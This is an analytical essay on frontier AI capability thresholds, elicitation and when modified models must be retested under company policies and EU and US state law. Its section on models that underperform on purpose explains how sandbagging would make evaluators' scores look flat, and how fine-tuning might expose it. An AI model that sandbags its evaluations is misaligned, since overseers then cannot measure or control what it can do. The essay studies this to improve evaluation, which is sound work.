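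Gringras and Salahshoor call the overall problem the "publication elicitation gap", but much of it comes from testing older or cheaper models, whereas the elicitation gap as defined above compares different ways of using the same model. They didn't rerun any of the papers' tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model or better methods. About half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general, so a reader who sees that "AI" failed at a task may learn only that an old model failed with its reasoning switched off.

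The audit covers only academic research, but developers' safety tests can also leave out important methods. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier sets of cyber tests, including ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK and US governments had run on leading models. Most allowed repeated attempts, but none included repeated prompt revision, fine-tuning on the model's own successes, or automatic redesign of the scaffold.

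### Models that underperform on purpose

All these estimates assume that the model does its best when evaluators give it a good enough method. A sandbagging model would deliberately underperform whichever method they used. Suppose a model could succeed 60% of the time but holds its score to about 20%. The evaluators double the token budget, improve the prompt and build a better scaffold, and get 20%, 21% and 20%. They conclude that performance has levelled off and that the gap is about 1 point, when it is 40. Flat scores are normally reassuring, but sandbagging, the behavior evaluators most need to detect, would produce them too.

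A more skilled red team doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Redwood Research therefore separates what people could get a model to do from what it might do when its circumstances change. If a model that held back during evaluation also held back when criminals used it, they would get the same poor results as the evaluators. The danger is greater if the model performs fully for criminals, if they can train it to stop holding back, or if it might use the hidden ability for its own purposes.

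Fine-tuning on the dangerous task may bring out the hidden ability, as it often did with password-locked models. According to Redwood Research, evaluators can rely on this only if three conditions hold. The model must underperform on the training tasks as well as on the final test, or the training has nothing to correct. The training must reward better performance, which is difficult if human graders can't recognize the model's best work or if human experts' demonstrations are worse than what the model could do alone. And the improvement must carry over to the final test. If any condition fails, a low score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

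AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when its researchers told them to, but that it had no evidence of models attempting this on their own. To detect this, Redwood Research suggests looking for a sudden break from the trend set by earlier models, or for failures on easy problems by a model that solves harder ones. Ordinary errors or a low token limit could also explain why a model passes every component test but fails the whole task, so evaluators would need other evidence before they suspected it of holding back.

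## How capability thresholds are worded and how developers decide they are crossed

Whether a model has reached a capability threshold depends partly on how the developer worded the threshold. For example, a model that needs a scaffold to complete a hazardous task may fall short of a threshold about what a model can do alone, but meet one about what a person could do with it.

### Models, actors and baselines

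The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The other covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A system reaches this second threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that, with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

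OpenAI judged Astra by the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole process of making a known or new threat without human help.

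In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, given tools, it can find zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when told only the goal.

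OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, arranges almost the same definitions in numbered tiers. To reach the cyber tier that corresponds to High, a model must also substantially help small organizations.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses broader wording. Its critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models whose help to actors with low to medium resources adds to the expected harm "at severe scale". The April 2026 version also introduces tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but less than severe.

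| Threshold | What must have the ability | Assumed user | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | AI systems | People with basic technical training | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | AI systems | A well-funded team | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, biology, High | The model | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | The model, or the model connected to equipment | An expert, or nobody | None stated |
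| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | A model with tools, or the model | Nobody, beyond setting the goal | None stated |
| Google, weapons, critical | Models or systems | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| Google, cyber, critical | Models or systems | None stated | A world without generative AI |

The companies also differ on how hard their testers must try to elicit these abilities. OpenAI has the most specific rule, under which testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. Google aims to use "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power, so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with the model. Anthropic's current policy doesn't specify a method or amount of elicitation.

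In the running case, OpenAI's rule would have required the testers to try any suitable scaffold that already existed, but not to anticipate one invented later.

### Does the skill have to be new?

Most of these thresholds specify an outcome but not how the model came to enable it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as High if a novice can create a known biological threat with its help, whether the model learned a new component skill, became better at combining old ones, or only needed a better scaffold.

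The baselines also compare each model with a fixed point in the past rather than with the previous model. Suppose a novice using the tools of 2021 would succeed at some hazardous task 2% of the time, and each of five successive models adds 4 percentage points. No model looks much more dangerous than the one before it, but a novice using the fifth succeeds 22% of the time, eleven times as often as in 2021. A fixed baseline therefore catches the series of small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

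But companies can use a more recent baseline when they choose safeguards. Google considers whether other public models have the same ability with weaker protections, because releasing its own model would then add less risk. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. A model can therefore cross a threshold measured against a 2021 baseline and still get lighter safeguards because similar help is available elsewhere.

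When OpenAI chooses which risks to track, one of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it with existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI. It applies this to the harm as described, including its scale, its cost and who causes it. So if AI lets a novice do what only an expert could do in 2021, the harm can be net new even if every skill involved is old. OpenAI applies the criterion to a whole category of risk and doesn't repeat the test each time it rates a model.

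The word "novel" in Anthropic's policy refers to the weapon. A model could therefore reach that threshold by combining familiar techniques to help design a new weapon, and a completely new skill might not be enough if it only helped people make known weapons. OpenAI's Critical level similarly concerns new kinds of threat or attack. Google considers "meaningful new capabilities" when it decides whether to reassess a later version of a model, but they are not part of its thresholds.

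OpenAI comes closest to describing composition in a category called Long-range Autonomy. This covers a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The model in the running case would have gained something very like this ability when it began to complete the whole task. But Long-range Autonomy is a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. The category matters mainly when a model is already High or Critical in another area, because OpenAI then requires a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm.

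Thresholds for automated AI research depend even more on outcomes. One of Google's thresholds applies when people have used a model to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates, so the company can confirm it only afterward. Anthropic's threshold applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold increase in a year.

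In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the speed condition requires progress to become faster than before. If progress from other sources slowed by half and AI made up the difference, the overall rate would stay constant, so the model wouldn't meet the condition. Anthropic reasons that this trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

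### What a proxy test can rule out

Developers can't safely test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon by having a novice try, so they use proxy tests, which measure skills they think the harmful task requires. If a skill is in fact necessary, a model that lacks it can't do the task, but having the skill doesn't show that the model can. OpenAI likewise says that some of its own tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

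OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies and expert testing. The committee weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

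Astra's biology rating shows how this works in practice. OpenAI expects novices to struggle most with laboratory skills that written instructions don't fully convey. It used four tests of those skills, and based the threshold scores on how well human experts did. OpenAI reported these results:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
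| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge at each stage of making a threat | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the third test only when OpenAI counted its refusals as successes. The company does this to get a cautious upper estimate, because a model may refuse questions it could answer. Three of the four results were above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated Astra as High. It called this a precaution that it might reverse after laboratory trials. It also suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative.

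OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra had reached Critical in biology. They tested whether Astra could predict experimental results, such as how a mutation changes what a protein does. Astra fell short on all four, even in a version trained not to refuse. On the protein test, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical.

This conclusion is weaker than the logic of ruling out suggests. OpenAI set the thresholds for three of these tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting them was difficult. The tests are also meant to measure skill at designing new threats, but a model can reach Critical by carrying out the whole process of making a known threat. SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested gpt-oss, gave Astra longer tasks, such as reproducing biological AI models from published papers.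 Those tasks test whether a model can complete a whole project on a computer, but not in a laboratory.

A model might also fail a component test and still use the skill correctly as part of a larger task, as some of Qu's small models did. A separate tool can sometimes supply a skill the model lacks. OpenAI partly allowed for this by giving Astra specialised biology models in one test.

### When a developer can't rule it out

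Since a low score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, developers have to decide how much doubt they will accept. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution, when it had no direct evidence of this but couldn't rule it out. It doesn't say how likely a crossing has to be before it does this.

A model reaches Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness if Google can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

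In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to explain the risks from misaligned models, and how it had reduced them, once a model could automate AI research to a certain level. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had already promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This allowed Anthropic to do much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, without settling whether it had.

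This approach is sensible when the extra work is small compared with the possible harm. It is harder to apply when crossing a threshold would mean stopping development. Under OpenAI's framework, even a precautionary finding that a model is Critical can halt its further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

### How OpenAI rated Astra's cyber abilities

OpenAI's first finding about Astra's cyber abilities was precautionary. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached the finding on the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It published no scores and didn't describe the scaffold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

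OpenAI agents running a cyber test had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, which makes it harder to tell how much the evidence about Astra slowed development by itself. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models OpenAI planned to release.

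By September, OpenAI had more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

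The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI ran Astra at the highest reasoning effort in Codex, its standard coding scaffold, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI also provided source code and common research tools. Experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer it.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, opening a single web file then let the attack escape the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in a well-defended operating system and gain full control from an ordinary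 user account.

The experts contributed no plan and Codex is a general-purpose scaffold, so it seems fair to attribute this ability to Astra itself. The budget was large, but OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't limit how long the model may take or how many copies may work together.

OpenAI didn't say in its announcements of 7 August and 1 September whether it trained Astra for offensive security work or whether the ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning. The threshold applies either way. But if the ability came from general training, it is likely to appear in other companies' models too, whether or not those companies intend it.

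### Better parts or better combination?

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges and on ten long scenarios in which a model had to plan an attack, carry it out and recover from failures. On the short challenges, the success rate rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra for simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws. It barely changed for avoiding detection, from 51% to 52%. On the long scenarios, the average success rate more than doubled, from 27% to 59%.

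This looks like the running case, in which a model already good at the parts becomes much better at the whole, but small gains on the parts could explain the improvement. If a scenario had eight independent steps, a model that succeeded at each step 85% of the time would complete the scenario about 27% of the time, and a model that succeeded at every step would always complete it. The short challenges also may not match the steps in the scenarios, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from better combination. OpenAI didn't need to know how much did to decide that Astra was Critical.

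Irregular's results also raise a question about the rating, because OpenAI's threshold is about hardened targets and Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In another set of 226 challenges using real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser engine and a mobile device, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

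Different test conditions may explain some of the disagreement. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access and dozens of helper agents. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". In Irregular's browser test, the browser's content sandbox was off, so the flaw Astra found wouldn't have been enough to take over an ordinary browser. OpenAI reported an attack that got past the sandbox.

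OpenAI's successful tests should count for more than Irregular's failures, which show only that Astra didn't succeed under Irregular's conditions. It is less clear that Astra can break into "many" such systems, because OpenAI describes complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system. The zero-days that Irregular found in other products make that claim more plausible, and OpenAI was probably right not to wait for more examples.

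### A dangerous model without a cyber threshold

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had similar abilities. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, the model worked in an agent scaffold with little human guidance. It could find zero-days in both open-source and closed-source software and write working proof-of-concept exploits for them. It also did so well on nearly all existing cyber tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic offered the model only to vetted partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and monitored their use of it.

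Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The table in its current version covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though no cyber threshold required it to, whereas OpenAI had to decide whether Astra met a written definition before it knew which safeguards its policy required.

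A company can act on a dangerous ability that its thresholds don't cover, so a missing threshold doesn't prove that its safeguards are weak. But without a threshold, outsiders can't check whether the company should have acted sooner, or hold it to the same decision for the next model.

### Vague words and private judgment

Even a written threshold can be hard to check. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level for biology doesn't specify how many novices a model must enable. It could mean 0.01% of them or all of them, so if 10,000 novices tried to make a weapon, the threshold might be crossed when one succeeded or only when all of them did.

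AI Lab Watch also objects that the High level for cybersecurity focuses on automation, although AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. The original model in the running case might already have given experts this kind of help. AI Lab Watch thought the Critical level sounded extremely high, but OpenAI decided that Astra had reached it less than a year and a half after publishing the level.

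The companies largely make these judgments themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. The policy requires outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and its public version omits important information. When a model passes one of Google's alert thresholds, Google can change that threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

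Outsiders also have little basis for judging whether a developer tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities. OpenAI reported the scaffold and running times for Astra's attacks on the browser and operating system. More generally, it says it uses various elicitation methods, including scaffolds and prompting "where relevant", but doesn't estimate how much more other methods might reveal. Its framework requires fine-tuning only for models whose weights it plans to release, although someone could steal the other models' weights and fine-tune them.

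In a 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic found that some tests had left out simple techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and began to track such omissions. It also extended the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to rush.

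Developers defend flexible rules mainly by arguing that precise ones go out of date. Anthropic's first policy included figures such as using 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below each threshold. Anthropic dropped them in 2024, arguing that new research can make fixed methods obsolete and that nobody could yet justify an exact buffer. It now asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and accepts that people may disagree about what counts as a good one. It would prefer outside bodies, and eventually governments, to decide which arguments are good enough.

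Developers can reasonably choose not to fix their tests in advance, since several of OpenAI's stopped being useful within a few model generations, but that doesn't justify leaving the thresholds themselves vague. A company could state what share of novices must succeed, or how many well-defended systems a model must be able to break into, and still change its tests whenever better ones appear. It could also publish how much money, time and expertise it used for elicitation, so that outsiders could compare this with the resources an attacker might have.

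In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. The company was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

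## When a modified model has to be tested again, and by whom

A capability rating describes a model as it was when the developer tested it, using the methods available then. Company policies and laws have different rules for which later changes make the rating out of date, and the easiest way to compare these rules is to apply each one to the same changes.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 computing operations, and the model passed every component test for a hazardous task but failed the whole task. Three things might happen next:

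- **A cheap fine-tune.** Someone trains the model on 300 worked examples, and it learns to combine the steps. If the model has 400 billion weights and goes through 2,000-token examples three times, this takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly a fifty-millionth of the original training.
- **An expensive fine-tune.** Someone uses 8 × 10^25 operations, 40% as much as the original training, to improve the model's writing in several languages. It still fails the hazardous task.
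- **A new scaffold.** A stranger publishes software that lets the unchanged model complete the whole task.

A good rule would require new tests after the cheap fine-tune and the new scaffold, but not necessarily after the expensive fine-tune.

### Anthropic's fixed triggers

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had numerical triggers for new tests. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic had to test a model fully if it was "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully tested. A model met that description if it was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic defined as "4x or more in Effective Compute", or if "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated.

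Effective compute, like Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, converts better performance into an equivalent increase in training compute. It counts the efficiency of the algorithm as well as the number of training operations, so doubling both quadruples effective compute.

The expensive fine-tune wouldn't have met the fourfold trigger, because it hardly changes performance on dangerous tasks. The cheap one might have, but only if the automated tests included whole tasks. If they tested the steps separately, the scores would stay the same and effective compute wouldn't appear to rise. Anthropic also planned to track effective compute during initial training, before any fine-tuning.

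The six-month trigger made up for some of this. Anthropic measured it in calendar time because it had no good way to estimate how much improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and agent scaffolds add to a model's capabilities. The new scaffold and the cheap fine-tune would therefore both have led to a full test eventually, but if either appeared a week after the last test, Anthropic could wait almost six months before testing again.

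Anthropic tried to allow for this delay in its tests. Its testers had to judge whether a model would stay below each threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of tests. This allowance was meant to cover modifications made through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service or by people who stole the model.

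Training on 300 examples is hardly a surprising advance. If it took the model past a threshold, the original verdict was probably wrong under this policy, not just out of date. However, Anthropic acknowledged that estimating the effects of future modifications was "very difficult".

### Replacing numbers with judgment

The current version of Anthropic's policy has neither trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analyzed. For models it uses only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

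Comparing a new model with all earlier ones can miss the danger of fine-tuning a smaller model. Suppose Anthropic has already analyzed a very capable model, then fine-tunes an older and smaller one that can now complete a hazardous task. Under this comparison, the smaller model doesn't need a separate analysis because it is still less capable overall. That would be reasonable if both models had the same safeguards, but not if the smaller one had weaker ones because Anthropic had thought it less dangerous.

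The next risk report should cover the change, but each report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A change made the day after that date might not appear until the following report, about seven months after the change was made. The same delay applies to the new scaffold, because Anthropic doesn't deploy a new model when an outside developer publishes software.

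OpenAI's triggers are broader. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the existing safeguards report doesn't address. This includes agent systems that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. It also includes major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or download its weights.

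Smaller updates count if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This rule is weak because it applies only after OpenAI notices the increase. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below the High level, it also presumes that the new model needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. This presumption works poorly for a fine-tune that uses very little data and does not improve the model's scores on the component tests, because there may be no reason to suspect that capability has risen.

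In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed checking earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. Such a rule could catch a model that learns to combine skills during a large training run, but probably not one that learns from 300 examples.

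Google has the most direct rule for developers' own fine-tunes. It fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases to a few trusted testers. It usually checks later versions after each round of further training, considering their origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter forms of its dangerous-capability tests.

Google repeats the full assessment if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the change could seriously undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Because either kind of change meets the first condition, Google doesn't have to decide whether fine-tuning created a capability or improved an old one. Google regards versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, but it still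 checks the new versions.

Even so, 300 examples of one kind of task might not affect a general benchmark score. Google would be much more likely to detect the change if its lighter tests included the whole hazardous task, but those tests are optional.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a change is significant, and outside reviewers have criticized this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research group, finds that the risk reports improve transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting". The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes Google's reliance on internal judgment.

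### When someone else's modification counts under EU law

An AI company's policies don't bind an outsider who downloads its model and fine-tunes it. The EU's AI Act can, if that person becomes the "provider" of the modified model, the person or company legally responsible for it. The Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

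In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission explained that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, it uses a compute test:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

For the model in these examples, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The larger fine-tune is above it, so whoever did it would normally become a provider. The smaller one is below it by a factor of about 15 million, and the new scaffold doesn't count because it uses no training compute. The test therefore catches only the larger fine-tune, which is the one change of the three that didn't make the model more dangerous.

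Modifiers may not know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't reasonably find out or estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the level at which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk (10^25). The same modification could therefore make someone a provider if the original figure is secret but not if it is public.

Because the threshold is a fraction of the original compute, it also rises as models grow. The law presumes systemic risk when a new model is trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations. Someone could use more than six times that amount to modify the model in these examples without crossing the one-third threshold.

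The guidelines have a different rule for the original developer. If the developer modifies its own model, the result is still the same model under the law, regardless of how much compute the modification used. The developer remains responsible for it and can't avoid reassessing it by keeping the fine-tune small.

### Reassessment under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, describes what that reassessment involves. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their tests. Signatories must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and test it with scaffolds and tools that at least match those they expect people to use with it.

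Following this rule should prevent some later surprises. If criminals could easily collect the 300 examples, the developer should have tried something similar before release. If the new scaffold resembled software that people already used, the developer should have tested that too. The duty can't cover a method nobody had thought of, so the code also requires signatories to update their assessments.

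A company must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case that the risks are acceptable has materially weakened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives examples such as further training that materially changes what a model can do, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents. The code's examples also include access to more tools, more computing power for running the model, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. If the company is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the changed model.

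These rules base reassessment on a modification's effects rather than its training compute. A developer would have to reassess its own model if it knew that the low-compute fine-tune had taught the model to complete the hazardous task. It would also have to reassess the model with the new scaffold once it had good reason to think the scaffold made the earlier results unreliable. The high-compute fine-tune wouldn't need a full reassessment if lighter tests showed no material change.

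Signatories also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI lists three exceptions: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, OpenAI will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The first exception can be read in two ways when only a scaffold has changed. A company that treats capability as a property of the weights could skip the update, but one that defines it relative to a budget could not. The second reading fits the code better, because the code's examples of material changes include tools and computing budgets, which don't alter the weights.

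### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would be covered, because its total is 1.1 × 10^26.

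A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model on 300 examples doesn't qualify. An outsider who did the expensive fine-tune wouldn't qualify either, because 8 × 10^25 is below the threshold. In Europe, the same outsider would normally become a provider.

Covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define how large a modification has to be to count as substantial, but it requires these large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide, and to follow those frameworks.

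California therefore gives legal force to the companies' own definitions. If a company has promised to report any fine-tune that enables a model to complete a new hazardous task, it has to report the fine-tune that used little compute. If it defines substantial modifications by compute, it may have to report only the one that used a lot. The new scaffold doesn't require a report under either definition unless the developer releases a modified model with it.

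New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it should give much the same results in these three cases.

### How the rules compare

The table assumes the developer fine-tunes its own model, except in the row for the Commission's guidelines, where an outsider does. In every row, the scaffold comes from an outsider.

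| Rule | Cheap fine-tune that teaches combination | Expensive fine-tune that changes little | New public scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | At once if automated tests show a large gain, otherwise within six months | Within six months | Within six months |
| Anthropic, current policy | In the next risk report, or sooner if the model is significantly more capable than all those analyzed | In the next risk report | Possibly in the next risk report |
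| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | If OpenAI notices a significant increase | Probably not | If OpenAI decides to revisit its tests |
| Google | A check after training, then a full assessment if the change is material | A check after training | Only through monitoring or more frequent tests |
| EU guidelines on modifiers | No | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, before release, if the change is material | Probably not | Yes, if the developer has reason to doubt its earlier results |
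| California | If it meets the developer's own definition of a substantial modification | If it meets the same definition | No |

The EU's compute test determines who is responsible for a modified model, and its code of practice determines when a responsible company must reassess its model. A fine-tune that uses little compute can fall outside both rules when an outsider does it, because the outsider doesn't count as a provider and the original developer may never hear of it. If the developer does hear of it, the code may require a new assessment of the original model, since an easy modification has shown that the earlier assessment understated the risk.

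### Why regulators still count compute

Compute rules miss recombination that needs little training because they measure how much training someone adds, not what the model could already do. Most of the compute behind a hazardous ability may go into the component skills, which the original developer has already trained. Supplying the missing order of steps can then take almost no compute. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, which suggests that many important modifications will fall far below the one-third threshold.

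Regulators have practical reasons to use compute anyway. A company can estimate compute before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, and so learn its legal duties in advance, but it can't know then what dangerous abilities a fine-tune will produce. If the law applied only to modifications that created such abilities, every small firm that modified a model would have to test for them just to learn whether the law applied. Few firms have the expertise for this, and it would be unwise to give thousands of them detailed tests of biological weapons skills.

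Compute is also a reasonable guide to which companies are training the most powerful models from scratch, but it is a poor guide when someone starts with a model that is already powerful. I think regulators are right to use it to decide who must maintain a full testing program, but wrong to treat a small amount of compute as evidence that a modification is harmless. When a developer updates its own model, a short test of whole hazardous tasks would be much more informative than the amount of compute used, and the developer already has the staff and tests to do this.

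Outsiders can fine-tune published weights, and testing every version they make would be impractical. The developer therefore has to test easy modifications itself before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### When only the scaffolds improve

A new scaffold can make an old evaluation misleading without any further training, and the scaffold's author may not realize it. The author probably tested the scaffold on ordinary programming or research tasks. Rules for model developers don't require scaffold authors to test for dangerous capabilities, and scaffold authors may not have the means to do so.

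A developer that offers its model through an online service is better placed to notice, because it can see how people's software calls the model and whether more users are completing long tasks that used to fail. A developer that has published its weights can't see this when people run the model on their own computers. It can still watch for popular public scaffolds and test them, as can government institutes and independent evaluators. If a criminal group keeps a scaffold to itself, none of them will see it before the group uses it, and they may not see it even then.

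The EU code has the clearest requirements for monitoring after release. Signatories must collect information that could show whether a model's risks are still acceptable. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting problems, and watching software repositories and public forums. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed.

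The companies' own commitments are less definite. OpenAI monitors changes in elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". Google says it may test more often if the rate of progress suggests that its safety margin is no longer adequate, and it tries to learn from monitoring after release. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but this duty generally begins only after something has gone wrong, so the publication of a better scaffold doesn't trigger it.

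In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. This practice could make monitoring more useful, and a developer could make such a condition specific enough to act on. For instance, it could choose harmless tasks with the same structure as the hazardous one, try each popular new scaffold on them, and repeat the test on the hazardous task whenever the success rate rises from 20% to above 40%. This would miss scaffolds that help only with the hazardous task, but it would detect general improvements in combining steps, so the developer wouldn't have to wait for an incident.
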